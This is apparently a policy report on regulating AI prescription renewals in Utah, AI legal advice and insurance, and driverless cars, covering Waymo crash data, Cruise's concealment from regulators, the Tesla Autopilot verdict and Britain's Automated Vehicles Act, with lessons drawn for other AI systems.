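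The FDA has begun to make supervised exceptions. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real patients without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has relaxed rules for people as well as for products. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials relax named rules for approved companies that agree to provide data and accept limits. In January 2026 a start-up called Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions.

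The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is a signed contract despite its title. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when the AI renews prescriptions, and not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The agreement also relaxes some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Privacy law still applies, and an injured patient can still sue.

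A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. If the case looks routine, the AI can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time. The AI cannot start a new medicine or change a dose.

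The agreement covers 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Some of the drugs, such as vitamin C, are very safe, but others include antidepressants, birth control and the blood thinner apixaban. For a drug like apixaban, refusing a renewal can do as much harm as wrongly granting one. A patient who runs out has a higher risk of a stroke, but one who keeps taking the same dose after her kidneys begin to fail could bleed dangerously.

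Doctors' checks become lighter as Doctronic's trial goes on. The company's agreement lists what it must measure but doesn't set a score it must reach. A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement with explicit pass marks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

| Stage | Doctors' check | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients (Doctronic) or requests (Legion) | Every case, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | None stated | More than 98% agreement |
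| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | None stated | More than 99% agreement |
| Later | A monthly sample, 5–10% of renewals for Doctronic | None stated | None stated |

Doctronic also has malpractice cover for the AI's decisions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests this could influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains that the state asks applicants for their insurance policies before it signs, but the agreement does not appear to require a minimum amount of cover. The amount would matter to a patient who suffered a stroke, since a start-up may have little money of its own.

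### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results Utah published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

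Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would accept about 655 of those and the second another 43, leaving about 22 that neither would approve without knowing more. The AI would send the other 280 requests to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, although the state has started an independent review. The doctors saw only what the AI had collected, so they might not have known if it failed to ask about a symptom. The 97% figure is also generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Even so, it would miss Legion's first pass mark, and the initial 91% would fall well short, though the two companies may measure agreement differently.

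The trial is also too small to detect rare, serious harm. If 250 patients renew their prescriptions and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400, which would be far too high for a service intended to handle millions of renewals.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because most of those measurements come in later stages. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

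After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every case. The office can amend the agreement in writing, but cutting review to 10% would remove much of the evidence the second stage was meant to produce.

### The doctors' objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the trial after it had begun. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state in April to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026)).

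The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. This response answers the board's objection for the first stage of the trial but not for the later stages, which are the trial's purpose. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

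The board's complaint about the process is the stronger one. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), five AI specialists oversee the programme, none of them a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board, which it could have done before the launch.

The board compares Doctronic with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, but Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a program that asks eight sets of questions every time might well be more careful than a busy clinic. The state could test this by having independent doctors grade a few hundred Doctronic renewals and a few hundred from ordinary clinics, without knowing which were which.

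Doctronic's AI may also need the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, and Utah cannot waive federal law. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic therefore depends on the FDA continuing to hold back, and a new commissioner could change course.

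Utah is expanding its AI physician experiment. By October it had four medical pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had agreed to take part (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Legal advice without a lawyer

Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. Definitions of legal practice vary, but they usually include applying the law to one person's situation. A website can explain eviction law, but it may be breaking the law if it tells a tenant which defence to use against her landlord.

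In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, as the unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature quickly changed the law to allow such software if it clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer. Most states have no similarly clear exemption, so a company offering AI legal advice nationally has to guess how dozens of authorities would treat it.

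The bans also apply to people who charge nothing. Upsolve, a New York charity, wanted to train volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits by filling in a one-page form. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the First Amendment protected this advice, but in September 2025 an appeals court set his order aside and told him to apply a test more favourable to the state. A charity offering the same help through a chatbot could expect at least as much difficulty.

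Utah's Supreme Court opened a separate sandbox for legal services in August 2020. It allowed supervised legal work by companies with non-lawyer owners and, for some services, by unlicensed people or software. The court's innovation office has recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That rate is reassuring about obvious disasters, but it may miss less visible harm, because a client who loses a case through bad advice may blame the judge. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for ordinary lawyers.

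In 2021 Arizona instead let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, provided that each firm has a lawyer responsible for compliance. This gives legal businesses access to investors who could pay for expensive software, but it doesn't let the software practise law on its own. The state also began to license paraprofessionals, who can represent clients in some cases without being lawyers. Researchers at Stanford found that the number of firms under the ownership rule grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025. Over the same period Utah's sandbox shrank from 39 participants to 11, after the court began to concentrate on services for people whom lawyers weren't reaching.

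### Insuring the user

A licence matters less if someone reliably compensates people who get bad advice. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) argues that lawsuits will rarely provide that compensation. Providers' terms of service often disclaim responsibility, proving what went wrong inside an AI system is expensive, and many of the companies are too small to pay damages. Users would also need a lawyer to sue, and they probably turned to AI because they couldn't afford one.

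In one example, an airline cancels Joe's flight and won't refund his $50 ticket. A lawyer would charge $500, so he would normally give up. If an AI tool costs $10, suing is worthwhile if he has more than a 1 in 5 chance of getting his $50 back. But the tool might invent a precedent. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who was representing himself to pay $10,000 after he filed a brief full of fictitious cases. Even a 1 in 200 chance of a penalty like that would cost Joe $50 on average, more than the $40 he could gain after paying for the tool.

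Amir and colleagues propose liability insurance that would pay users through a simple claims process when a service fell below a set standard. If 1 in 10,000 users lost $10,000, cover would cost each user about $1 plus the insurer's expenses. Premiums would be higher for services that made more mistakes, and this would replace having a lawyer check every answer.

Insuring AI legal advice looks more practical than insuring frontier developers against catastrophes, because the losses are small and frequent enough for an insurer to learn how often they occur. Insurance still wouldn't compensate people who never discover that their advice was wrong. The insurer would also have to decide whether a user lost because of the AI or because the case was weak. And one error, such as an outdated filing deadline, could hurt thousands of users in the same week. A state would also have to change its ban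 on unlicensed practice, because insurance wouldn't make the service legal.

### Does AI improve care or access to justice?

The best evidence in medicine comes from AI that reads images. In a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and selected the scans that needed a second reader. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and did 44% less reading. According to the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group was no worse off. American hospitals would save less time because only one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

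The evidence for language models is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by other doctors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards. OpenAI, which made the model, also helped run the study.

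Patients using a chatbot alone may get much less out of it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description. People who consulted the same models identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Participants often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap suggests that developers should test their products on patients as well as on written cases.

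Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six legal tasks with and without AI. Two AI tools raised their productivity on most of the tasks, by between about a third and 140%, and often improved the work. This could help people who need lawyers if it lowers prices or lets legal aid offices take more cases. But no published trial seems to have given AI to people without lawyers and compared what happened to them in court, so the claim that AI widens access to justice still rests mostly on its low price and availability.

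### Obstacles besides the law

Even an authorised device may see little use. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims and reported in 2023 that only two uses of AI, for heart disease and diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims each. By then the FDA had authorised over 500 AI devices. Claims understate total use because hospitals don't bill for some tools, but a clinic will often do without software if insurers don't reimburse it. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, planned to begin an experiment called ACCESS in July 2026 that pays for patients' results rather than for each service. This could increase the use of some AI products more than a faster FDA review would.

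Data can be just as hard to get. Doctronic has access to a patient's prescriptions and her answers to its questions, but not necessarily to her health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to that record. The reviewing doctors asked for laboratory results, among other things, so access would probably settle some of their disagreements with the AI. But requiring it could exclude patients without a regular doctor, who may need the service most.

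Doctors also worry about malpractice claims, with some reason. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. A hospital that buys the software therefore creates evidence against its doctors whenever they disagree with it, even if the doctors are usually right. Doctors might protect themselves by ordering an unnecessary scan each time the AI raises a false alarm. A sandbox that waives licensing rules doesn't reduce the malpractice risk, because patients can still sue.

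### Whom licensing protects

Licensing exists because most people cannot tell a good doctor or lawyer from a bad one until it is too late. The state checks a professional's training in advance and can take away her licence if she proves dangerous. But an AI company can shut down and leave nobody to discipline. Professionals also profit from keeping competitors out, which is a reason to be suspicious when they defend the rules, but they may still be right about safety.

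Barriers to using AI in medicine and law harm people who otherwise get no help. All but five of Utah's 29 counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal. Preliminary state figures show that the number of these doctors per person fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024 (Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review). The shortage is worse in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in America, estimated in 2022 that people on low incomes got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

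Suppose an AI service gives good advice to 90 of every 100 tenants facing eviction and bad advice to the other 10. For tenants who would otherwise have no help, the service does more good than harm unless bad advice hurts a tenant, on average, more than nine times as much as good advice helps. Tenants who would otherwise hire a lawyer whose advice is good 97% of the time pay less but run a higher risk of bad advice. A ban would protect these tenants but take help away from those with no alternative, and the latter are far more common in eviction courts.

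The balance of risk and benefit can be different in medicine. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient, and patients whose prescriptions have run out can often get new ones with a phone call. Doctronic also offers video visits with a doctor for $39. The AI's benefit therefore depends on how many of its users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that patients failing to take their medicine leads to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in America. But he attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

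The bans also no longer keep people away from AI advice, because anyone can ask a general chatbot about their medicine or their landlord. They mostly restrain companies that would build narrower services, test and insure them, and report their mistakes to a regulator. States could exempt such services for tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, such as small claims or renewing an allergy medicine, and keep a professional in charge of the rest. Utah could help other states choose which tasks to exempt by asking each Doctronic patient what they would have done without the service.

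## Driverless cars

Utah would need a much bigger trial to find out how often Doctronic's AI seriously harms a patient. Driverless cars have already produced that kind of evidence. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. American regulators require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of its safety record.

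### What the crash data show

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025. It took Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and used police records and traffic data to estimate how often human drivers crash in the same places, in similar vehicles and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured anyone, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (plausible range 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

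Waymo's latest figures use much the same method and cover all 271.3 million miles. They show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
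| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In some of them, another driver hits a stopped Waymo from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The result also depends heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, but the estimated human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Its cars therefore look 90% safer in San Francisco and 71% safer in Phoenix. A city with better drivers than Phoenix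 might gain less.

Waymo's September announcement called the data "unequivocal", which is too strong. Waymo chose the cities, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways. It also covers too little driving to assess deaths separately, because at the national rate human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

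Another reason for caution is that Waymo supplies the mileage data and employs researchers who worked on the study. Insurance claims provide a partial check, though Waymo also took part in the research on them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that research, which covered 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

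*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crashes, across every company that reports them, so it doesn't rely on the companies' mileage data. This method can't measure how often driverless cars crash, but the results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. We can infer little from it about other companies' cars, which run on different software.

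### Rules written for a driver

In America the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A driverless car's software is arguably part of the vehicle and a replacement for the driver, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it.

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet its standards, some of which are written for cars with a human driver. For example, a car must have a brake pedal. Waymo has mostly avoided this problem by adding its equipment to ordinary cars, so its robotaxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, which passengers should not touch.

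A company that wants to leave out the controls needs an exemption, which lasts up to two years and generally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for a robotaxi without a steering wheel, and withdrew the application in 2024 without receiving a decision. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, obtained the first commercial exemption for a driverless passenger car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). At the maximum rate, Zoox would need almost two years to build a fleet as large as Waymo's.

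Techdirt reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, interpreted the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". If Tesla can ignore the process and keep its cars on the road, companies that sought permission will have waited years for nothing.

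In June, NHTSA's parent department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The government is also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). These driving requirements are more important for safety, because a car can meet every equipment standard and still drive badly.

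The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would raise the exemption cap to 90,000 vehicles a year and require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. A House subcommittee narrowly approved the bill in February, but it does not appear to have become law by early December. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from accidents for holding the technology back. These lawyers do have a financial interest, but people injured by a driverless car also have good reason to want access to a court.

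State rules vary widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and a company needs another agency's permission to charge passengers. Arizona requires much less, which helps explain why Waymo began its driverless service there. States are now writing rules for driverless trucks. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and lawsuits as the trucks move from testing to regular use.

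NHTSA's most useful rule for driverless cars is probably its 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes, even minor ones. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a serious crash, up from one. NHTSA publishes much of the data. Without the order, nobody outside Waymo could have checked the company's crash counts, and a less careful company could have published only its mileage.

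The agency now has fewer people to read these reports. Its staff fell by more than a quarter in the first half of 2025, from about 770 to about 555. Those who left included several specialists in automated vehicles, and it is unclear how many of them the agency has replaced.

### What Cruise did not say

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The car's software then misclassified the collision and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

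Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it only the video up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it played the full video, but its own lawyers investigated and found that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing it all, and that nobody told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented its safety record. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its penalties later came to roughly $2.1 million, including a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi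 business in December 2024.

General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the missing information was not the only reason Cruise failed. Its safety record may not have been very good either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, although the Cruise data covered less than a million miles. But a human driver caused the first collision, and if Cruise had described the second one honestly, it could probably have kept its permits for longer and perhaps recovered.

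The power to suspend a permit made this possible. A company can treat a $2 million fine as a business expense, but a suspension stops its taxi service.

### The Tesla verdict

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it, so a Tesla using it is not a driverless car. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

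Her family and Angulo sued Tesla for a defective design and inadequate warnings. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the automatic braking.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

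The case shows that ordinary product law can deal with a partly automated system. The jury divided the loss between the driver and the company without needing a special AI statute. The lawsuit also uncovered important crash data that Tesla said it could not find. An expert working for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer.

However, the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla kept selling Autopilot throughout. Tesla can afford to pay $243 million. The jury could also see that a car had hit someone, while families suing over chatbots have a harder time proving what caused a death.

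### The November recalls

Waymo's cars were breaking traffic laws in 2026 even as its injury figures improved. Some had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The company issued a recall in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update to the whole fleet. It said every affected car had been running the new software since 17 November. But NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. On 6 November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

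The crash-reporting order would not have revealed the illegal passes of school buses, because Waymo reported no collisions with the children or the buses. In Austin, the school district told the regulator what the cameras on its buses had recorded. A company must report a collision that scratches a bumper, but it does not have to report an illegal pass that could have killed a child. The reporting rules for frontier models have the same gap.

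Later in November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the DMV acted because three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

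Within days Waymo announced two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem, which it said had caused no crashes or injuries.

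Waymo's safety statistics don't rebut the DMV's case for the ban, because they exclude freeways. The ban also preserves most of the benefit, because Waymo can still operate on California's city streets, where the evidence for its safety is best, while it fixes the software for roads where the evidence is poor.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle who is responsible before many driverless cars arrive. Its system rests on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which covers insurance, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers authorisation and safety (Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*, 2026).

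Suppose Priya has a car that the government has authorised to drive itself on motorways. While driving itself, the car changes lanes and hits a motorcyclist. Under the 2018 act, her insurer must compensate him, and he does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who was at fault. If Priya is injured, she can also claim from her insurer, but the insurer can refuse to pay her if she failed to install a safety update that she knew was essential.

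Priya also has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drove. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible instead, as the law firm SHMA explains. The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation. Priya keeps some duties, such as insuring the car, and loses her immunity if she does not respond in time to an alert to take over. A robotaxi has nobody in Priya's position, so a licensed operator must look after the vehicle and its passengers.

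Government inspectors can enter premises and demand evidence to investigate a crash. Like Britain's air accident investigators, they look for the cause and do not assign blame. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise's conduct in San Francisco would have been much riskier for its managers under this law.

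The 2024 act requires the government to set safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of "careful and competent human drivers", the law firm Burges Salmon reports. Waymo's studies compare its cars with an average that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could be safer than that average and still fail the stricter British test. The government's consultation on the principles closed only in September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin, so companies do not yet know how officials will measure whether a car meets the standard.

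Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, when ministers expected driverless cars by 2026. They later moved the date to 2027 (Moran, 2025, *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027*). To reduce the delay, the government brought forward commercial pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver (Zenzic, *Self-Driving Pilots Fast-Tracked*). The permit rules for these services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). Waymo plans to operate in London and is working with Allianz Partners on insurance and claims.

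From 7 January 2027 the law will also restrict how companies market automated driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Companies will not be allowed to suggest that a car can drive itself when it cannot, which addresses part of the problem in the Tesla case before anyone crashes. The rest of the system should follow later in 2027. The system has hardly been used, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

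### The cost of a year's delay

In early 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars, driving more than 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, replacing them with average human drivers for a year would cause about 46 more of these crashes. A rule that slows the whole industry could lead to many more, because it also postpones the years when far more driverless cars would be on the road.

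If driverless cars eventually do 1% of American driving, replacing human drivers mile for mile, they will cover 32 billion of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, crashes by human drivers would kill 384 people over those 32 billion miles. If driverless cars halved the number of deaths, they would save 192 lives a year. This estimate assumes a much smaller reduction than the 95% reduction in Waymo's serious crashes, because the evidence on deaths is thin and does not cover freeways.

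If a rule delays every stage of the industry's growth by one year, it also leads to 192 more deaths in total, even if very few people would have used the cars in the first year. Suppose the cars would have saved 50 lives in the first year, 100 in the second and 192 in each year after that. With the delay, they save none in the first year, 50 in the second, 100 in the third and 192 in each year from the fourth. By the end of the fourth year they have saved 342 people instead of 534, and the difference stays at 192 in later years.

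The estimate is proportional to the cars' eventual share of driving, so if that share were 10%, a one-year delay would lead to 1,920 additional deaths. The estimate would be lower if robotaxis mostly replaced buses or encouraged people to make extra trips. For Britain, which has about 1,600 road deaths a year, the original assumptions give only eight additional deaths.

A year's delay could still be worthwhile if regulators used it to find a fault that would have killed more people than the delay, or to prevent a scandal that would have set the industry back by more than a year. But a delay provides neither benefit if the application sits unread or the agency has too few staff to examine it.

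### What other AI systems could borrow

Of the rules for driverless cars, crash reporting would be the easiest to extend to general-purpose AI. The crash-reporting order works because it has a low threshold, applies to every company and produces public data. A near-miss rule for AI agents could work the same way if regulators published the totals. Regulators would also need to know how many tasks the agents performed, because ten break-ins in a billion tasks is a much lower rate than ten in a thousand. Tasks are harder to compare than the miles that driverless-car companies report.

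Regulators could also issue permits for particular uses of AI, as they do for driverless cars. California took Waymo off freeways but let it keep driving on other roads, and a regulator could similarly stop an AI agent from making payments while letting it continue to draft letters. Neither this kind of limit nor a shutdown switch would work on models that people have already downloaded.

Britain's rule that an insurer pays first would suit some AI products with frequent, modest losses. If an AI agent sent a customer's savings to a fraudster, for example, the customer could get her money back while the developer and the deployer argued about who was at fault. Car insurers can set a price because they have records of millions of crashes, but insurers of frontier developers have no comparable records for catastrophes.

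Britain could not so easily give chatbot users the same immunity. Priya does not tell her car how to change lanes, so punishing her would achieve little. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime has chosen what it does, and the law should still hold them responsible.

The safety comparison is also much harder to make for other AI systems. A driverless car has one main task, and its worst mistakes leave a damaged vehicle or an injured person, whereas bad legal advice often goes unnoticed. Researchers could still compare a narrow service, such as prescription renewals, with the people who now provide it, but no single figure could measure the safety of a general-purpose model.

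Waymo began in a few places and expanded as it gathered evidence, but an AI developer can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. A gradual release would let a developer find common faults while they affected fewer people. It would be much less useful against a rare catastrophe, because the first case might kill thousands of people before anyone could issue a recall.
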